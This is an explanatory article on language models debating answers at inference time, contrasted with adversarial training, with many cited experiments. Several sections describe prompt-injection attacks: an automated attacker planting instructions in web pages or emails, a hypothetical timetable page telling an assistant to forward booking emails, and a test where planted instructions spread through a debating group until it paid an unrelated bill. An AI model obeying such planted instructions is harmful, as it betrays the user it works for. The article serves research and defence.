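# Adversarial Debate Between AI Models at Inference Time

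## What it means for models to debate an answer before giving it

In inference-time debate, one language model answers a question, a second model (or a second copy of the first) argues against the answer, and a final step determines what the user sees. Developers can build this by prompting existing models, without new training. It uses more computation than a single answer because every objection and every verdict requires another model run.

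### Training, inference and sampling

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a developer runs the model on text and tasks and gradually changes the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model on a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Debate at inference time therefore doesn't change the weights, unlike adversarial training, which changes them by training the model on inputs designed to make it fail.

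At inference, the model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so a single different pick can change the rest of a solution. The same model may therefore solve an arithmetic problem correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on another.

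This variation often persists even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs at this setting of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The runs differed because the number of requests the server handles at once changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This slightly changes the results, which can affect which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

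Variation in a model's answers is useful when there is computation to spare for more than one attempt. Test-time scaling means spending extra computation at inference without changing the model's weights. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides it into parallel forms, which generate many independent outputs and then pick one, sequential forms, which work through a problem in steps, and hybrids of the two. Under this scheme, a debate among several models is a hybrid.

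How much the extra computation helps depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six frontier models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per attempt raised scores by about 12 percentage points on a dozen problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Going from 64,000 to five million tokens added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times the usual one added 0.3 points.

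Those figures count only a model's best submission, and in half the runs the software gave the model a score for each submission. An ordinary user gets one answer and no score for it. Extra computation may well produce a right answer at some point, but a person or model still has to recognise it, and debate is one proposed way to do that.

### Proposer, critic and judge

Three roles are common in these debates. The proposer gives an answer. The critic examines that answer and argues against it where it finds fault. The judge, a model or a person, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. The prompts set the roles, so one model can fill all three in turn.

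Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 10:40 and arrives at 13:15. The proposer answers 2 hours 25 minutes. The critic objects that two hours from 10:40 is 12:40, and 12:40 to 13:15 is another 35 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The judge adds each answer to the departure time. The proposer's answer gives 13:05, which is too early, and the critic's gives 13:15. The judge accepts the critic's answer, and the user sees 2 hours 35 minutes.

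The critic contributed a second calculation, laid out in steps small enough for the judge to check. It had no timetable that the proposer lacked. The critic could instead have missed the slip or confidently objected to a correct answer, and the judge could have sided with the wrong party. Many formats therefore add a rebuttal, a further turn in which one side replies to the other. A rebuttal can rescue a correct answer from a bad objection, but it can also give the proposer another chance to persuade the judge of a wrong answer.

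Researchers use "debate" loosely. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Its criteria exclude one-way feedback, so the train exchange would not qualify until the proposer had a chance to reply. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes deliberative debate, in which several models show one another their answers and revise them, from adversarial debate, in which two sides compete before a judge. A good result for one is weak evidence for the other, because the models do different things and the final answer is produced differently.

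### Four ways an exchange can end

In the train example, a judge decided the final answer. The proposer could instead have revised its own answer, a group could have voted, or a selection step could have picked one of many candidates. Among the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, the group decides the answer in 52.3% and a judge decides it in 39.1%. A few use a judge only if the models fail to agree.

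When a judge decides the answer, debate helps only if the judge can tell which side is better. A correct objection makes no difference if the judge cannot follow it.

Revision does away with the judge and hands the objection back to the proposer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the net effect as

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × d

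where p is the share of first answers that are right, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Take a proposer that is right 80% of the time. If revision repairs 30% of its errors and spoils only 10% of its correct answers, accuracy still falls by two points, because there are four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. A good proposer thus needs a very discriminating critic. In their experiments, two low-cost models criticised and then revised their own work. Accuracy moved by less than a point on competition mathematics and on programming. On multi-step tasks in a simulated set of apps, where the models reviewed their own progress every two steps, it fell by 7.2 points.

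A vote selects the most common answer without requiring any model to assess the reasoning. It works best where answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but it discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Other groups talk until they agree, and *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes agreement by more than half, by more than 66%, and by everyone. The better rule seems to depend on the model. *L-MAD* (2026) found in tests on legal reasoning that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters (weights) or more, while voting did better with models of about 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was flawed.

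Selection picks one answer from several candidates. It can fail because no candidate is correct or because the selector rejects a correct one. Yang and colleagues measured these two failures separately. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced at least one correct answer in three tries on 38 of 60 mathematics problems, but when it read its own three answers and chose one, it submitted a correct answer on only 30.

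They also compared ways of selecting an answer, with no critic involved. In programming, they applied each selection rule to the same saved programs, from five models on 100 tasks each. A model acting as judge delivered 376 correct submissions out of 500. Keeping the program that passed the most of the example tests published with each task delivered 453, a gain of 15 percentage points, when only 457 of the pools contained a correct program at all. Much of the judge's shortfall arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised its count from 376 to 437. In mathematics, where there were no example tests to run, the judge with the same safeguard got 186 right out of 292 and a plain vote got 182, a difference that could easily be chance.

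### From a training method to a prompt

The two-sided game with a judge began as a proposal for training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, were concerned with tasks so hard that a person could not say whether a model had done them well, and so could not tell the model during training what to do more of. Their remedy was to have two agents argue and let the person judge the argument. The simplest version has five rules:

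1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have decided too early after either of the first two exchanges. The debate stops only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The hope for this method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat whether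 this holds in a given setting as a question for experiment. They also use complexity theory to argue that debate could in principle settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

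After training, the agents could skip the debate and stop at the second rule, where they state their answers. The paper adds in parentheses that "agents could simulate debates at test time to strengthen answers".

Five years later, researchers began doing something similar with ready-made models. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted copies of ChatGPT to answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, without training or a judge. On arithmetic problems, a single copy scored 67.0%, a majority vote among several copies 69.0%, and the debating group 81.8%. In a search that ended in July 2025, Motger and colleagues counted 14 studies of such methods from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025.

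### Debate against the same computation spent another way

Debate scored 15 points higher than a single answer, but it also used far more computation. Three copies of a model debating over two rounds write six answers, and in the second round each copy also reads the others' answers. A fair test of whether opposition improves answers would therefore compare debate with other uses of the same amount of computation.

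To count the tokens a debate uses, suppose a question is 200 tokens long and every message is 300. One independent answer then uses 500 tokens, counting both input and output. In an exchange like the one about the train, the proposer also uses 500. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes an objection, using 800 tokens. The judge reads all of that and writes a verdict, using 1,100. The three model calls use 2,400 tokens in total, as many as 4.8 independent answers.

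For groups, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula. If K models debate for T rounds, and each reads only the others' latest messages, one debate costs as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of an ordinary answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. On the lengths above, r is 0.6, and three models debating for two rounds cost as much as 9.6 independent answers. A vote among three is a weak opponent for that.

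Two methods will rarely match on every resource they use, including tokens, money, waiting time, the number of answers and outside tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require an exact match. Debate is credited with a gain only if it beats a method that used at least as much of the resource in question, and a gain is ruled out if debate fails to beat a method that used no more. The train exchange used as many tokens as 4.8 answers, so it would have to beat a vote among five answers to earn credit, and failing to beat a vote among four would count against it.

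Whether debate appears to help often depends on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined published studies that compared systems of communicating models with both a single answer and several independent answers combined without discussion. The systems beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over the combined answers. Most of these studies set out to test debate sceptically, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

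Direct tests disagree, but only slightly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. Average accuracy was 80.4% for a single model, 84.4% for three models debating for three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote among nine independent answers. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the models kept rereading a growing transcript.

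*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024. It compares methods by estimated running time on 1,000 exam questions. Debate's best score was 70.0%, against 68.7% for voting. The lead is slim, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and is the best of several configurations.

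Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if every model receives only the same question, their messages cannot contain any information about the answer that the question did not already contain. A perfect reasoner would therefore gain nothing from reading them. Real models are far from perfect and do gain from further work on the same facts, as the train example shows, but a fresh attempt at the sum without debate might have caught the error just as well.

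Discussion itself is more likely to help when the models hold different pieces of the evidence, when an outside check such as running a program shows which changes are improvements, or when the models tend to make different mistakes. The 2018 digit game met the first condition, since the debaters saw a picture that the judge could not. The 2023 debaters were all copies of ChatGPT, read the same question and had no outside check.

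## How debate at inference differs from adversarial training

Adversarial training and debate at inference both use an opponent to expose mistakes. In adversarial training the opponent looks for inputs that the model fails on, while in debate it looks for faults in one answer.

### Training a model on the inputs that fool it

Much of the theory of adversarial training comes from image recognition. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose differences no person would notice. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. Training against such examples repeats four steps:

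1. Take a training input and search for a permitted change to it that makes the model fail.
2. Pair the changed input with the right response, which for an image is the label of the original.
3. Update the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give that response.
4. Attack the updated model, since changes that fooled the old weights may no longer work and others may.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this procedure as a single objective:

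min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The model's weights are θ. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from S, the set of permitted changes. In the experiments, the attacker could alter every pixel, but only by up to a small fixed amount. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D, the range of examples the model is meant to handle.

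The formula's inner "max" finds the most damaging permitted change to each image with the weights fixed. The outer "min" finds weights that keep the loss low even on those altered images. To approximate the inner part, Mądry and colleagues calculated whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. They moved every pixel slightly in that direction, trimmed any change that exceeded the limit, and repeated the process. They then trained the network on the resulting images as if these were ordinary examples.

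If the loss were small for every change in S, no permitted attack could fool the network. Nobody can check every change to an image, so the evidence for such a guarantee is indirect. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are hard to find by this kind of search. Their best network for handwritten digits labelled more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%. Even a perfect score would cover only the changes in S, so it would not guarantee correct labels for rotated images.

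### The same method on language models

With a language model, the attacker changes text. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give the matching objective for harmful requests:

min over θ of E [ max over x̃ in A(x) of E h(x, y) ]

Now x is a harmful request, and A(x) contains the prompts an attacker can make by rewording x or adding text to it while keeping its intent. The attacker picks one of these, x̃, and the model generates a response y to it. The function h is 1 if the response helps with the original request and 0 if it doesn't. The inner E averages over the responses the model might generate, and the outer E over requests. Training therefore aims to lower the rate at which the model complies with the attacker's most effective prompt.

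Text makes it harder both to find attacks and to specify the right response. A person can reword a request in endlessly many ways, so the search for attacks takes far more computation and covers a much smaller share of them. The right response is harder to specify because a refusal is a whole text, which the model produces token by token. Developers usually train the model towards a fixed refusal, which, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out, mostly teaches it how to begin. If an attacker can force the reply to open with compliant words, the model may continue to comply, even if it almost always refuses when it writes the opening itself.

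Their remedy uses two copies of the same model. One copy reads the attacked prompt and writes a reply. The other reads the request without the attack and, at each point in that reply, computes the probabilities of what it would write next. Training moves the attacked copy's probabilities towards these, including at points where it has already started to comply. On two models, attacks succeeded less often after this training than after a leading earlier method, although the models still refused some harmless requests.

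Other work also trains the attacker, so the attacks improve as the model does. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker and defender share one set of weights. With a Llama 3.1 model, sharing weights sometimes led the attacker to refuse to write attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives each role its own weights and does not require the two sides' rewards to be exact opposites.

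OpenAI has run this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that a model working for somebody else will follow them. In each round, the software picks a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. The attacker tests versions of the text on the defending model and submits one, and the defender continues its task from that point. The attacker earns a reward if its planted goal succeeds, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, and both models' weights change. Training the attacker took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

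OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task left out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. These are large gains over earlier models, but a determined attacker can try many times.

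Some adversarial training continues after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on web pages for its user. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that when the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it.

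### The objective of debate at inference

Debate has an inner and an outer part too, but the weights stay fixed throughout. For a question q, the aim is to find

the answer a with the highest value of [ min over c of J(q, a, c) ]

where c is a criticism of the answer and J is the score that the judge gives the answer after reading the criticism. The "min" finds the criticism that hurts an answer most, and the outer step picks the answer that still scores highest after its worst criticism. Nobody can list every answer and every objection, so working systems sample a few of each.

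In the train example, suppose the judge initially scores the wrong answer, 2 hours 25 minutes, at 0.8 and the right answer, 2 hours 35 minutes, at 0.7. The best objection to the wrong answer lowers its score to 0.1, while the best objection to the right answer is muddled and lowers its score only to 0.6. The right answer therefore wins, although it scored slightly lower before the objections.

The adversarial training objective contains y, the correct label. When developers train a model against harmful requests, they also know in advance that it should not help. The debate objective has only J, the judge's opinion, because nobody has the correct answer at inference. If a false objection persuades the judge, it counts as a strong objection in the "min", and a correct answer can lose.

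| | Adversarial training | Debate at inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary varies | Inputs to the model | Arguments against an answer |
| What changes afterwards | The model's weights | The answer to one question |
| Which failures it targets | Failures that an attacker can trigger and the attack search can find | Errors that a critic can find and a judge can recognise |
| When the cost falls | Before release, and again at each retraining | On every question that the models debate |
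| What remains without the opponent | A changed model, with whatever resistance it has learned | The same model as before |

A developer pays for adversarial training once per version of a model, however many people use it, but pays for debate each time it is used on a question. The developer can use debate as soon as the model is released, and can reserve it for questions where an error would have serious consequences.

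### One wrong answer and one hostile input

Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model makes a mistake about the 10:40 train. Debate can correct it for that user, but the model may repeat it tomorrow and need correcting again.

Adversarial training can't help this user, who needs an answer now, but it might help later users if the error has a pattern. For example, a search for inputs that cause the error might reveal that the model often fails when the minutes run past the hour, and the developer could then train it on such cases with the right answers. If the model instead makes the error on one attempt in twenty, whatever the times, the error doesn't depend on the input and the search would find little. Ordinary training on more arithmetic would probably help as much.

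Suppose the assistant looks up the timetable on a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's booking emails to a stranger. A model that met thousands of planted instructions in training, and earned rewards for ignoring them, may ignore this one too and answer the question from the timetable. This protection needs no second model and adds no delay. It can still fail if the instruction is unlike anything in the training data.

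How much debate helps here depends on what the critic reads. A critic that sees the user's request and the proposed action, but not the web page, can object that the user didn't ask to send any emails. If the critic also reads the page, it is exposed to the same instruction, and a critic that is a copy of the assistant probably has the same weakness. An objection to the assistant's final answer also comes too late if the assistant sends the emails while it is looking up the train. The critic would have to examine each action before the software carries it out.

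### Debate as a defence against hostile inputs

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested debate for this purpose directly in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They gave pairs of models 100 prompts that people had written to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. The models answered, read each other's replies and revised their own, with no judge. Some had instructions to be harmless, while others had prompts that pushed them towards harmful output. The researchers scored the replies with a classifier that estimated how likely each was to be offensive.

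A version of Llama 2 with much of its safety training undone, given a harmful prompt, started with an average score of 0.62. Two rounds of revising its own work lowered the score to 0.53, while two rounds of discussion with a harmless Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 0.43. The harmless model's score rose from 0.28 to 0.36. In this pair, the harmless model influenced the harmful one more than the reverse, but other pairs did worse. When Chern and colleagues paired a neutral copy of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a harmful copy, the neutral copy's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 and the harmful copy's rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

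The benefit in the Llama experiment came from a partner with different training and a different prompt, but a real attacker's prompt would often reach every participant. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a coordinating model that wrote the final answer. All five copies received 100 harmful requests with added text designed to defeat their safety training. The attacks succeeded 88% as often as they did against a single copy. That is a modest reduction for a system that runs the model many times, and the comparison does not show whether five separate answers and a vote would have done as well.

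Debate gave more protection when the attack reached only some of the copies. *MADBench* also planted false documents in the reference material of three of the five copies. This turned right answers into wrong ones 74% as often as the same attack on a single model. In one case, three copies gave the false name from the planted documents and two gave the right one. The coordinating model compared their evidence and chose the right name.

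In tasks where the models could act on files and emails, planted instructions did more damage to a debating group than to a single model in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one task, the user had asked only for a change of address, and the attack tried to make the models open an unrelated bill. A single GPT-4o opened the bill but changed only the address. In the group, two copies at first recommended paying the bill. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the coordinating model sent the money. Each copy had read the others' messages as advice from colleagues, so the planted instruction could also spread through the discussion.

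Newer models were harder to mislead. When three of the five participants worked together to push a wrong answer, they overturned 28.3% of the answers that a GPT-4o group otherwise got right. The figure was 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The debate format was the same in all three tests, so the improvement came from the models.

A single model may also resist attacks better if it uses the extra computation to reason for longer instead of debating. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without adversarial training for the tasks in question. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as reasoning time increased, in some cases almost never, though there were important exceptions.

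### Training by debate

Developers can also use debate in training, where they update the debaters' weights based on the judge's verdicts. The opponent still attacks arguments, as it does at inference. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate in this form, and in their proposal a trained agent can skip the debate at test time because its opening answer should already be one it could defend.

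Irving and colleagues did not offer debate as a substitute for adversarial training. They write that it "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues" and expect to need other methods alongside it. Their game rewards an agent for beating the best opposing argument on the questions it receives, but it does not search for strange or hostile questions. An agent could therefore learn to argue honestly in training and still fail on an input unlike any it had seen. They also worried that training might not stabilize. Both agents might become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies. If one then started lying again, it could beat the other.

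Six years later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the first experiment in which this kind of training clearly made a judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters were two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, and both could read the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier debate judgments, saw only the debaters' speeches and the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech after reading it.

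The debaters first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. Then, for each speech by the debater in training, the software generated two versions, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's side. Training made the version that left the judge more confident more likely. The reward did not use the correct answer, so the method could in principle work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

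The debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this stage and 67% afterwards. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of training for consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

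Training for debate and training for consultancy also produced different habits. Debaters quoted about twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Consultants seem to have quoted less, though that result varied a lot between runs, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

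Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge compare two cases, and rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without having seen the other's speeches. Debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for a reply, were as accurate as those with two.

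The experiment also did not test the original hope that a model trained through debate would give true answers without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so the debaters never had to choose one, and the judge still read a full debate at test time. The result does show that training can make debates more useful to a judge.

### Putting debates into the weights

Some newer methods train a single model on debates. This moves the computation for debate from every question to the training stage, and the model keeps some of the benefit when it later answers alone.

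Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, had groups of models discuss questions until they agreed or ran out of rounds. If they ran out of rounds, a majority vote settled the answer. The researchers then trained one model on the results. A response earned 2 points for matching the group's answer and up to half a point each for using the right format and being short. Across six open models, training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems altered to trip models up, by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6% alone, 60.8% in a debate of three and 66.2% alone after the training. Across the six models and five tests, the trained single model beat the three-way debate in 25 of 30 comparisons.

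The reward counts the group's answer as correct whether or not it is, so if the group agrees on a mistake, training reinforces the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues found that small models often dropped right answers for wrong ones that another model stated confidently, and they wrote a stricter discussion prompt to reduce this. Qwen 2.5 7B still fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after a second round of training.

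Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoid the problem of models agreeing on a wrong answer by training on mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the software puts two of them in a new prompt in random order. In one version, these are a solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then answers again. It receives a reward of +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, both on the first attempts and after reading the pair. This trains it both to solve problems alone and to judge between conflicting solutions.

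That second skill matters because, in the mathematical model of debate that *Learning from Self-Debate* builds on, reading other answers does not by itself make a participant more likely to be right on average. Participants improve only if they can tell good reasoning from bad. In tests on Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, models trained this way were more accurate than models given the same reinforcement learning without the paired solutions, both in group debates and when working alone.

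In their ACC-Collab framework, first called ACC-Debate, Estornell and colleagues (2024) train two models as a team, one to answer and one to criticise. The critic is still used after training, so the developer pays for both the training and the discussion of every question.

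## One model looks for faults in another's answer

A critic may be a model trained for the role, as in ACC-Collab, or an ordinary model prompted to look for mistakes. It receives at least the question and the proposer's answer. It may also receive the proposer's working, the documents the answer is based on, or the output of a program.

Prompts differ in what they ask the critic to return. In the train example, where the proposer gave 2 hours 25 minutes for a journey from 10:40 to 13:15, the critic could offer:

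- a located fault: 12:40 to 13:15 is 35 minutes, not 25
- a counterexample: a train that left at 10:40 and took 2 hours 25 minutes would arrive at 13:05
- a question: how many minutes are there between 12:40 and 13:15?

Pointing to a specific mistake shows the proposer what to repair and lets a reader check the criticism without redoing the whole problem. A counterexample shows that the answer is wrong but not where the mistake is. A question makes no claim that could be false, but it works only if the proposer's reply reveals the mistake.

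The critic's output can go to a judge, back to the proposer, or to a person. Software can also use it to discard the answer and request a new one, or the critic can rewrite the answer.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a proposer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A critic flags 14 of the 20 wrong answers, and the proposer corrects 7 of them. The critic also flags some correct answers, and the proposer gets a quarter of those wrong when it revises them.

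| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Answers repaired | 7 | 7 |
| Answers spoilt | 2 | 8 |
| Right answers after revision | 85 | 79 |

Both critics find the same mistakes, but revision based on one critic's feedback raises the number of correct answers by five, while revision based on the other's lowers it by one. At these rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling correct ones, revision helps only if more than a third of the flagged answers are wrong.

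A critic that improves one model's answers can worsen those of a more accurate successor. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, and the critic still caught 70% of the wrong ones and flagged 10% of the right ones, its criticism would lead, on average, to 1.75 repaired answers and 2.4 spoilt ones.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, five models without extended reasoning reviewed and revised their own answers. The revisions improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that did not exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer answers were right to begin with.

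False alarms do less damage if the software discards a flagged answer and requests new ones until the critic accepts one. For this use, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, rate critics by

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the example, the critic with 8 false alarms accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 12 points. The critic with 32 false alarms accepts 48 right answers and 6 wrong ones, or 89% right. That is a gain of 9 points, even though this critic lowered accuracy when the proposer revised its answers. Its false alarms mostly waste computation, because the next attempt may also be right. The formula assumes unlimited attempts, and it overestimates accuracy on questions that the proposer nearly always gets wrong, because each new attempt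 gives the critic another chance to miss the error.

### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, built a critic that only asks questions until it gives its verdict. They took the idea from the courtroom, where a witness who has said something false may contradict it when questioned about related facts. Their procedure has three stages:

1. An examiner model reads a claim and writes questions about it. The examinee, the model that made the claim, answers them one at a time.
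2. The examiner reads the replies and asks follow-up questions, for up to five turns, until it has no more.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it does neither, the software counts the claim as rejected.

In one example, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

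The tests used models from 2022 and 2023. On four sets of factual questions, ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and a claim was rejected if it failed at least two examinations. This caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims, but took far less computation, since each examination involved about seven questions. The examiner caught 87% to 99% of claims that the researchers had made false on purpose, so testing a critic on planted errors can overstate how well it catches natural ones.

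Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the success to follow-up questions. When GPT-3 examined itself on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, removing the follow-ups lowered a score that combines both measures from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from examining each claim three times, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so most of the drop seems to come from losing the repetition.

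Cross-examination fails when the examinee's errors are consistent with one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same answer when the examiner asked how many it has. The researchers read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some questions wrongly. An examiner that could look things up would depend less on the examinee's answers.

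### Written criticism for a human reader

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. People who reviewed summaries with the help of eight critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who reviewed them without critiques.

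The higher count could have meant that people were accepting bad critiques. To check, the researchers had writers plant a flaw in some summaries. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged the reviewers' objections about equally valid in both conditions (71% and 73%).

The benefit was less clear when the model used critiques to revise its own summaries. Revisions based on the best of several critiques were better than the originals, but writing eight new summaries and keeping the best did about as well with roughly the same computation. Revising eight times without critiques and keeping the best revision may have done better than both.

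Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

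The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Those that made more claims found more real bugs, but reported more imaginary and trivial ones too. McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each program and chose between them using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. Raising the bonus finds more bugs but also produces more false alarms. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

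CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of such answers. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems, because CriticGPT also selected which answers they reviewed. In the other three-quarters or so of the cases it selected, the reviewer found no problem that serious. A person can set such objections aside, but a proposer that revised after every one could easily lose accuracy. At the rates in the earlier example, at least a third of the flags must be right for revision to preserve accuracy.

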